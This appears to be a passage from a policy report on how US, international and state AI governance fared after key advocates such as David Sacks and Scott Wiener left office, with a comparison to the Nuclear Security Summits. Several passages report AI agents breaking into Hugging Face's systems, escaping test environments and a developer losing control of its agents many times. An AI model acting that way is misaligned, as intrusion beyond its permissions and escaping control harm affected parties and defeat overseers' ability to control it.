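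Very little of the agenda depended on Sacks or Krishnan for its adoption. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order before he appointed either of them. Much of the Action Plan also had support in both parties. A bipartisan House task force had already made 89 recommendations, and a hearing charter from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) notes that many of them match the plan, including wider access to computing power for researchers and better evaluation of AI. Kratsios shared the agenda and is still in office.

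The two men might have mattered in protecting the administration's hands-off approach to AI. Sacks left his post in March 2026, and Krishnan also stepped down that year. Within weeks of Sacks's departure, the White House was working on a scheme for government access to advanced models before release, which was at odds with that approach. Although the timing fits the pattern of an agenda weakening after its champion leaves, the shift is hard to attribute to Sacks's exit, because he was still influencing policy and because in April Anthropic had announced a model that alarmed officials who had never worked for him.

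### The order that Trump delayed

The draft that reached Trump in May allowed developers to volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. A White House team had spent months negotiating it, and companies had accepted invitations to a signing ceremony on 21 May. Trump called off the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already on their way to Washington. He told reporters he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

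Several accounts give Sacks the main credit or blame. According to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, told others that he had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call, and she and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were unhappy about it. Sacks had taken part in internal reviews of the draft, so his colleagues thought they knew where he stood. MundoNow's *Trump frena orden sobre inteligencia artificial tras presión de David Sacks* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting, cites an official who complained that Sacks had called the president without telling even his own team. Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating on safety and that a formal review would slow them down.

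Other accounts spread the responsibility more widely. Semafor reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg succeeded because they had allies in the National Economic Council and the vice-president's office, and that OpenAI supported the order. Musk denied any part in the decision, saying he had spoken to Trump only after it was made and hadn't known what was in the order, according to a Washington Post account relayed by the Greek site Enikos. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation".

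All these sources had an interest in their version. Officials who had lost an argument would rather blame a former colleague's secret call than admit that the president disliked their work, and it suited an opponent of the order to credit the president's own judgement. The accounts are compatible if Sacks gave Trump a reason to act on a dislike he already had. Trump had let the draft get as far as the invitations, which suggests that his dislike alone would not have stopped it that morning.

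Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony on 2 June, 12 days after dropping the May draft (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The signed order gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90, and it added the commerce secretary to the consultations. Some companies had been pushing for 14 days. The May draft already contained the clause ruling out any compulsory licence or permit for new models, so its presence in the signed order is not evidence of a new concession to Sacks.

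The cut from 90 days to 30 may also reduce the government's early access by less than it seems. In the order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", meaning the companies that get early access so that they can repair their defences, and not before its public release, as much of the coverage said. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and was still restricting it to such partners in June. The government could have access to a model released this way months before the public did.

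### How a former adviser kept his influence

Sacks had been out of his post for about two months when Trump called off the ceremony. He no longer had a formal place in the drafting, but he still knew what was in the text and the president still took his calls. He also has a seat on Trump's technology advisory council, and in October Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported that he was still advising Trump on AI. The definition used so far counts his resignation as an exit, although for most practical purposes he had only changed jobs.

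He could block the order without holding office because an order needs only the president's signature, so stopping it takes one persuasive conversation with the president. Getting an order written takes months of bargaining among departments, which someone without an office can't lead. Bessent and Wiles still had their offices, and they got a testing order back to the president in less than two weeks. A champion who leaves office therefore probably loses the ability to create policy well before losing the ability to block it.

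Like Sacks, Matt Clifford in Britain was an adviser who left during his leader's term. A year later, Andy Burnham abolished the technology department. Clifford could only object in public, because he had advised a different prime minister, whereas Trump was still president after Sacks left. An adviser's influence seems to end when the leader leaves or stops listening, which may not be when the adviser resigns.

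The same point applies to opponents. Somebody who wanted the testing order and stopped counting Sacks as an obstacle in March would have been badly surprised in May. People who plan around champions tend to ask whether their ally will still be there, but they should also ask whether an opponent who has left office can still reach the person who decides.

Sacks's victories since then have been harder to identify. In September he argued that liability for harmful products, rather than a system of government approvals, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). That month Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. His resignation set off a new round of demands for reform. Sacks suggested that it was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political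 ploy for major players*), but Trump still made several changes to AI policy afterward. None created an approval system, but Trump had his own reasons to avoid one, so that outcome can't be attributed to Sacks.

### Did the models matter more than the people?

There is a good argument that American policy changed because AI models became more dangerous, and that the attention to Sacks, Wiles and Bessent is misplaced. On this view, Claude Mythos Preview would have led to something like the June order regardless of who held their positions.

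The sequence of events supports this explanation. Mythos could apparently find security flaws in software used around the world. Soon after Anthropic announced it, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks, and plans for a new directive on AI and cybersecurity followed. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract at the time, so it was in a bad position to ask for favours. The order's content is also consistent with this explanation. While Biden's order had covered subjects ranging from privacy to jobs, Trump's dealt mainly with cyberattacks, the threat that Mythos had made people fear.

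The administration also moved far from its earlier position. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the June order resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked 16 months earlier. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, a much heavier intervention than anything in its voluntary order. When people adopt a version of a policy they campaigned against, a change in the problem usually explains this better than a change in staff.

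The timing complicates this argument, however, because Sacks left in March and Mythos arrived in April, so the personnel and the problem changed almost together. If Sacks had still been running AI policy that spring, he might have kept a testing scheme from being drafted at all. That possibility can't be ruled out, and his behaviour in May makes it more plausible, because he stopped a finished order from outside and would have had many more chances to weaken it from inside.

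The models themselves can't explain the order's details either. Mythos was the same on 20 May, when Trump was about to sign an order with a 90-day window, on 21 May, when he refused, and on 2 June, when he accepted 30 days. His position changed after different people talked to him. The order also left a great deal to a few officials. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, so a different director could run the scheme quite differently. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that this discretion could let the government use the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic.

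The order probably came about because of the models, though individuals account for much of its timing and strength. As a rough guess, once Mythos existed, Trump had about an 80% chance of signing some kind of testing order by the end of 2026, and Sacks's opposition lowered that by no more than 10 points. Without Mythos or a similar model, the chance would have been perhaps 10%. Sacks probably had a much larger effect on the length of the government's access, though the companies that had wanted 14 days were also partly responsible for that.

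A more alarming model can force officials to act, but it doesn't always produce a stronger policy, because officials still have a lot of discretion over how much to do. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which was a worse event than anything that had happened by the time Trump signed the June order. Nearly three months later, the White House's main response was still a voluntary agreement. The administration also circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

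### The White House Accord and Clayton's task force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that no court can enforce it. Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* that the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation.

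The accord has the weakest kind of legal footing. Officials met the companies in early December and announced deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models, and to announce how it will check that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place, and "will aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

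These dates give outsiders something to check, which many voluntary agreements lack. Audits could also create defenders for the accord. If six of the richest companies in the world hire outside firms to examine their models, the auditors will want the work to continue after Trump loses interest, much as airlines came to defend deregulation once they had invested in it. The weakness is that the companies choose and pay the auditors. La Nación points out that developers can limit what independent evaluators see and stop using them. In November, the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance.

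On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate all this as head of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The force includes the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology official, and it answers to Trump and Wiles, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. It has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

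Clayton is not obviously a champion. He took on a task the president wanted done while also running American intelligence, and there is little sign yet that he has used his own authority to push any particular measure. He has described AI as both an opportunity and a threat, and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", a view Trump shares. If Clayton left, Trump could give the task to another trusted official, although he took about six months to name a new czar after Sacks. The force would be in much more danger if Trump himself turned his attention elsewhere. It also answers to Wiles, who was angry when Sacks derailed the May order and might now be better placed to hear about such calls in advance.

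Putting an intelligence chief in charge may have a longer-lasting effect than anything Clayton does himself. The June order had already let the National Security Agency decide, using a classified test, which models the government should examine, while giving the commerce secretary only a consulting role. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. It could also make testing more durable, because security agencies have large budgets and support in both parties. Planners who care about whether the government tests models should probably welcome that, but those who want the public to learn the results should not, and CAISI's silence since the summer is a bad sign for publication.

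### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reported that at least seven Republican seats in the Senate and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands. From January 2027, Trump will face Democratic-led committees that can demand documents and call his officials to testify, after two years in which federal AI policy came mostly from the White House.

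Cantwell, who co-sponsored the failed 2024 bill on the safety institute, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Her new framework is more ambitious than that bill. It calls for enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Unlike champions such as Sacks and Reed, who lost their posts within a few years, a senator can reintroduce the same proposal for decades while waiting for a chance to pass it.

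The opportunity to pass AI legislation is limited. Revell (2026) stresses in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore Republican support. Democrats disagree about whether to license AI companies, tax them or make them liable for harm. But 66% of registered voters in an October survey wanted more regulation of AI, and some proposals on frontier safety have sponsors in both parties.

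The annual defence bill and the spending bills are the most promising route, because a president can't veto them without blocking much else that he wants. A spending bill could easily include more money for CAISI, and might also require it to resume publishing its evaluations. A legal duty on developers to submit their models for testing would attract far more opposition. Trump's signature on the June order doesn't suggest he would accept such a duty, since he agreed to that scheme only on the condition that it stayed voluntary.

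## Summits and leaders' agreements on AI, compared with the Nuclear Security Summits

An international summit series needs a new host each time, and each host has its own reasons for volunteering, whereas a prime minister can keep or abolish a national institute alone. Three summits have followed the one that Rishi Sunak held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Switzerland has agreed to host the next in Geneva in 2027. The series has continued for more than two years since Sunak left office, but later hosts have shifted its focus far from the extreme risks he wanted leaders to discuss.

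### From Seoul to New Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the second day, Sunak called the election he later lost. His co-host, President Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law that December, and South Korea's Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. The series could continue without either of them because France had already agreed to host the next summit.

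Yoon wanted South Korea to count as a leading AI power, and he added innovation and inclusiveness to Bletchley's theme of safety. The main results still concerned safety. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, along with a statement of intent to link their AI safety institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement about severe risks, such as AI that helps someone make a chemical weapon. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies, including one from China, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

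Emmanuel Macron called his February 2025 summit the AI *Action* Summit. He wanted to show that France was a good place to build AI, and he used it to announce €109 billion of investment. Safety became part of "trust", one of five themes alongside work, culture, public-interest AI and global governance. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the declaration, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the summit.

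The United States and Britain declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. JD Vance, the new American vice-president, told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned against heavy regulation. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

Modi hosted the AI *Impact* Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He wanted developing countries to get more of AI's benefits, for example through cheaper computing power and tools in their own languages. One of the summit's seven working groups was on safe and trusted AI. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China.

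Their return is weak evidence of agreement on safety, because the text was voluntary and committed them to very little. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The new commitments companies made in New Delhi covered data on how people use AI and better testing in more languages, but not what a developer should do with a dangerous model.

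Rotating hosts kept the AI summits going but also let them drift from their original subject, AI safety. Hosting gives a leader several days of the world's attention, so somebody usually wants to do it. But the host also chooses the name, themes and guests and drafts the declaration, and the summits have no charter or permanent secretariat that could hold a host to the original subject. It was therefore much harder to replace Sunak as the sponsor of a summit on AI safety than to find another leader to host a summit on AI.

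Sunak's defeat probably made little difference to the Paris agenda, though. Macron had planned a broader summit well before the British election, and Donald Trump's return would have made a strong text on safety hard for any host to secure.

### What lasted from Bletchley and Seoul

The International AI Safety Report has been the most durable result of the AI summits. Governments at Bletchley asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, to lead a review of what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. He produced an interim version for Seoul, a full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. About 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) have nominated members of its advisory panel.

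The report makes no policy recommendations, so a government can support it without promising to do anything. The United States still declined to back the 2026 edition, according to Time, and Bengio and his colleagues published it without US support.

AISI provides the report's secretariat, so the report now depends on Bengio's reputation and one government's money rather than on Sunak. Another eminent scientist could probably replace Bengio, but finding another government to run the secretariat might be harder.

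The network of AI safety institutes has also survived, with a new name and leader. Nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election victory, with the United States as its first chair. Members run the same tests on the same models and compare results to see how much a finding depends on the language of the test or how a laboratory sets it up. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator.

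By then nearly all the American officials who had started the network were gone. Such technical cooperation costs little and commits nobody to a policy, so a new government has little reason to leave. But the network has no authority to act on what its members find.

The companies' Seoul commitments are harder to judge. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set out the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20.

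METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in early 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there can account for at most nine. Some of the new ones were unfinished. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, published a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for a final version and released one in August.

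That same August, 60 British MPs and peers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing enough about its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its promises, and nobody had the job of deciding who was right. The Paris summit had been the deadline and so the obvious place to check compliance, but Macron's agenda included no formal review. Ministers at Seoul had also hoped to have proposals ready for Paris on when a risk becomes too severe, but the Paris declaration contained none.

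The technical work continued, but the work that depended on leaders questioning companies and each other mostly stopped. The frameworks now have a firmer legal basis outside the summits, because California and the EU require the largest developers to have one.

### Trump, Xi and the AI dialogue

Unlike a summit series, an agreement between two leaders cannot pass to a new host. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round before Biden left office. He and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

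Trump and Xi restarted talks on AI in September 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first exchange, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News). It took place during trade consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows. Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November.

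According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House and China's foreign ministry gave similar accounts of the agreement. However, the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the leaders had agreed to adopt it, while the ministry continued to call the technology AI.

Neither government has published a definition of an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether it would cover a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer the call. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese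 commentary in Wallstreetcn, called for the November round to settle much the same questions, including how quickly a government must report and what happens if it doesn't.

It is unclear whether that round took place. On 8 October a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry declined to give a date, according to a second Wallstreetcn item. United Daily News later reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November. But in December the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was still uncertain, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying reporting by the South China Morning Post. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI when their leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They may have met quietly on the 27th, but neither government seems to have announced a meeting.

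The leaders themselves discussed AI in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If so, this goes well beyond Biden's agreement with Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also much less secure, because it did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI must always remain under human control but did not mention military decisions.

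Both governments present the agreement as the leaders' own. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying he had set up the dialogue "at President Trump's direction". Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump has about two years left in office. He is 80 and Xi is 73, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

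An agreement that needs both leaders is riskier than one that needs only one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 5% chance a year of leaving unexpectedly. A particular leader then has a 90% chance of still being in office after two years, but the chance that both remain is 0.95⁴, or 81%. Loss of interest is probably a bigger danger than death or illness. Trump has been tightening controls on chip sales to China, and the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so either leader could let the AI talks lapse during a dispute about something else.

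There is reason to expect some kind of dialogue to outlast them. Biden and Trump agree on very little, yet both started talks with China on AI, so the idea isn't limited to one president. But Trump did not continue Biden's talks, and his successor may not continue Trump's. As with alliances, much will depend on whether that successor relies on the same domestic interests.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the current relationship allows, according to VOA. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him more room to talk. A president who thought China was catching up might feel less free to do so. Triolo believes an incident channel could stay useful even in a crisis if both sides can protect sensitive information. Regular contact between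 named technical staff would probably do more to keep the channel going than another warm meeting between the leaders.

### How Obama's summits worked

Barack Obama's Nuclear Security Summits are the closest precedent for a leader's personal summit series on a dangerous technology. In Prague in April 2009, he promised an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. He was mainly concerned with highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the materials terrorists would need for a nuclear bomb. Some of the uranium was in civilian research reactors with weak security.

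Leaders and ministers from 47 countries met in Washington in April 2010 for the first Nuclear Security Summit. South Korea hosted the second in 2012, the Netherlands the third in 2014, and Obama the fourth in Washington in the spring of 2016. The main purpose stayed the same, although South Korea gave more attention to radioactive sources and to the safety of nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident. Obama was in office throughout, and his officials helped prepare every summit.

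More than 50 governments could never have agreed on a demanding text, so the organisers let willing countries go further than the joint communiqué. Individual governments made national pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts", such as giving up their highly enriched uranium. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, known as "gift baskets". Senior officials met several times between summits to prepare, and each leader was under pressure to arrive with something to announce. At the next summit, governments reported what they had done.

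Ukraine shows how this could work. At the 2010 summit, President Viktor Yanukovych promised to remove all of his country's highly enriched uranium by the next one. The United States paid for much of the work and, in return for the uranium, helped build a new research facility in Kharkiv. The last shipment left in March 2012, days before leaders met in Seoul. Yanukovych fled the country in 2014 and Russia seized Crimea soon afterwards, but by then Ukraine had no highly enriched uranium left. A successor would find it harder to bring uranium back than to break a promise to guard it.

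The most ambitious joint pledge came in 2014, when 35 countries promised to build the guidance of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into their own rules and to invite outside reviews. The agency circulated the pledge as an official document so that other countries could join, and China and India later did.

In 2016 the White House counted more than 260 national pledges from the first three Nuclear Security Summits and said that governments had carried out nearly three quarters of them. Fourteen countries and Taiwan had eliminated all their highly enriched uranium and plutonium. These figures come from the summits' sponsor and rely heavily on self-reporting by governments, although it would be hard to fake a shipment of uranium.

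Some of this would have happened without Obama. The United States had already been removing such uranium from research reactors for years under George W. Bush. The summits probably sped up the work more than they changed its direction, by giving governments a date on which their leader would have to face the others. They may also have sped up ratification of a 2005 amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material, which needed more ratifications to take effect. It did so in May 2016, five weeks after the last summit.

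Obama missed his four-year target. The summits dealt mostly with civilian nuclear material, although more than 80% of the world's weapons-usable stock was outside civilian programmes. Russia, which has the largest stock, refused to attend in 2016.

### The handover and what followed

Obama's officials planned for the series to end before he left office. At the last summit, governments adopted five action plans for bodies that would carry on the work: the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two voluntary partnerships of countries. About 40 countries also formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group, whose officials meet every year around the IAEA's general conference. The IAEA held its own ministerial conference on nuclear security in December 2016, six weeks before Obama's term ended, and held others in 2020 and 2024.

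The institutions lasted, but progress slowed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material in its 2012 index, 24 in 2016, 22 in 2018 and still 22 in 2023. The 2020 index reported that improvements in security had slowed sharply and linked this partly to the end of the summits. The 2023 index found that security was getting worse in many places.

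Matthew Bunn, Nickolas Roth and William Tobey of Harvard similarly concluded in *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty* (2019) that work on nuclear security was continuing in many countries, but that it had lost momentum and senior officials were giving it less attention.

The end of the summits is only part of the explanation. Countries that could easily give up their material had mostly done so by 2016, and those that remained were nuclear powers and others with strong reasons to keep theirs. Cooperation between Russia and the United States had also collapsed in 2014, while Obama was still in office. Still, the timing fits the way the summits worked, since they made leaders worry about arriving without a new commitment. The IAEA could take over the reviews and training, but it couldn't put the same pressure on leaders.

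### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| | Nuclear Security Summits | AI summits |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's presence | Obama attended all four | Sunak was gone after two |
| Planned ending | Yes, within the founder's term | None |
| Existing body to take over | The IAEA, founded in 1957 | None with a comparable role; AISI supports the report and the network |
| Measurable pledges | Many, such as removing all uranium by a given year | Few; the deadline for safety frameworks is the clearest |
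| Checking | Governments reported at the next summit | No formal review of companies at Paris |
| After the founder left | Institutions continued and progress slowed | Technical work continued and the summits changed subject |

The comparison suggests that AI summits would have more lasting results if companies and governments had to report on earlier promises before making new ones. Such a review would require few resources, and a host could add it without a new agreement on AI safety. But its effect would be smaller than in the nuclear case, because the two problems differ in ways organisers cannot change.

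Once a country has given up its nuclear material, the work is usually finished. A safety test, however, covers only one AI model, and the developer may release a stronger one within months. AI safety work therefore has few clear end points like Ukraine's last shipment of nuclear material, and it needs continued funding.

Governments also owned or controlled most of the uranium in question, so a president could promise to remove it and then order officials to do so. By contrast, a prime minister who promises at an AI summit to test the leading models still needs their developers' consent. The uranium in old research reactors had little commercial value, and the United States could afford to pay countries to give it up, whereas delaying a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars.

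Governments also disagreed much less about nuclear terrorism than they do about AI. Countries at the nuclear summits argued over money, sovereignty and military stocks, but they all wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists. Several leaders still think falling behind in AI is the greater danger, which makes it harder to agree on a permanent institution to continue the work. In 2025 the UN created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue, which could in principle take over from Bengio's report and the summits, but the American government opposes giving the UN that role.

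A planned end to the AI summits might be a mistake. Obama's orderly handover preserved the work of the Nuclear Security Summits but ended the regular meetings of leaders, the last of which was in 2016. The AI summits are still running, so if a serious AI accident happened before the Geneva summit, the Swiss hosts could put extreme risks back at the top of the agenda without persuading anyone to start a new series.

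## AI laws after their sponsors move on: California, New York and the EU

A law should need its sponsor much less than a summit series does. California, New York and the EU test this because the politicians most closely tied to their AI laws have left the institutions that passed them, or will have left by early January 2027. None of the three laws has been repealed, but legislators have weakened them all, in California and New York to get a governor's signature and in the EU after the law entered into force.

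### Scott Wiener's two attempts in California

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Eight Californian members of Congress did too, as Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, although members of Congress do not usually intervene in state business. Both houses of the state legislature still passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

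Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models, whatever people used them for, and would miss smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. California's legislature has not overridden a veto for more than forty years, so his decision was effectively final. He then convened a group of experts to recommend something better, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's leaders.

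In February 2025, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly protected whistleblowers at AI companies, which disappointed some safety advocates, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In June, the governor's experts recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener added both to his bill, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047.

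SB 53 requires AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState (2025). It drops the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing dangerous models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) read this as a retreat from telling companies how to operate toward requiring them to disclose what they do.

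Because Wiener persisted, a suitable bill was already in the legislature when the experts reported. But another legislator could have sponsored their recommendations, while nobody could have replaced Newsom. As a rough guess, California would have had a one in three chance of passing such a law in 2025 without Wiener, and almost no chance with Newsom still opposed.

### The attack that SB 53 didn't cover

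SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, the state decided that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Legislators had narrowed the bill so that hacking had to be reported only if it caused physical harm, and the agents had physically hurt nobody. San Francisco Public Press had pointed out this gap before Newsom signed the bill.

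Mission Local reported that SB 53 also didn't cover later incidents involving Anthropic's and Meta's systems. Much of what the public knows about the hacks comes from outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research, who could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, though these might not have caught a flaw in one testing environment.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, turned to older, more general laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in an environment they could escape. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered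 subpoenas with little beyond what was already public. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each proven violation and court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

Bonta's lawsuit under general laws has so far done more about the July attack than the law written for frontier AI. He was not obliged to sue, and he had a political reason not to. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026. Half of it was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A more cautious attorney general might have accepted OpenAI's promise to strengthen its safeguards.

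The state needs insiders to tell it whether companies follow their own frameworks, and SB 53 may still help by forbidding retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger. The attorney general will also publish a yearly summary of such reports, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

Only the legislature can lower the threshold for reporting incidents, and Wiener, who is still a state senator, leaves it in January. He won Nancy Pelosi's seat in the US House of Representatives in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). Newsom can't serve a third term and also leaves office in January. Anyone who wants to lower the threshold will need a new sponsor and the new governor's agreement.

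### What Hochul changed in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also needed a governor's approval. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. It was tougher than SB 53. San Francisco Public Press found that it had larger fines, covered some models derived from the most advanced ones, and required companies to report incidents that had only the potential to cause serious harm.

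Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December to sign the RAISE Act. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it in their next session, and Hochul used this to bring the act much closer to California's SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, kept a requirement to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and the final deal created an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

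The compromise gave two large states similar laws, which MultiState suggested would be harder for the federal government to override than a single state's law. Bores's bill, even after Hochul cut it back, may therefore have made Wiener's law safer.

### Leading the Future's campaign against Bores

In November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the bill, the political group Leading the Future announced that it would oppose Bores's run for Congress. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that it had spent $7.6 million against him by mid-June 2026. Some of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir, although a Palantir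 co-founder is among the group's donors. Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million to support him.

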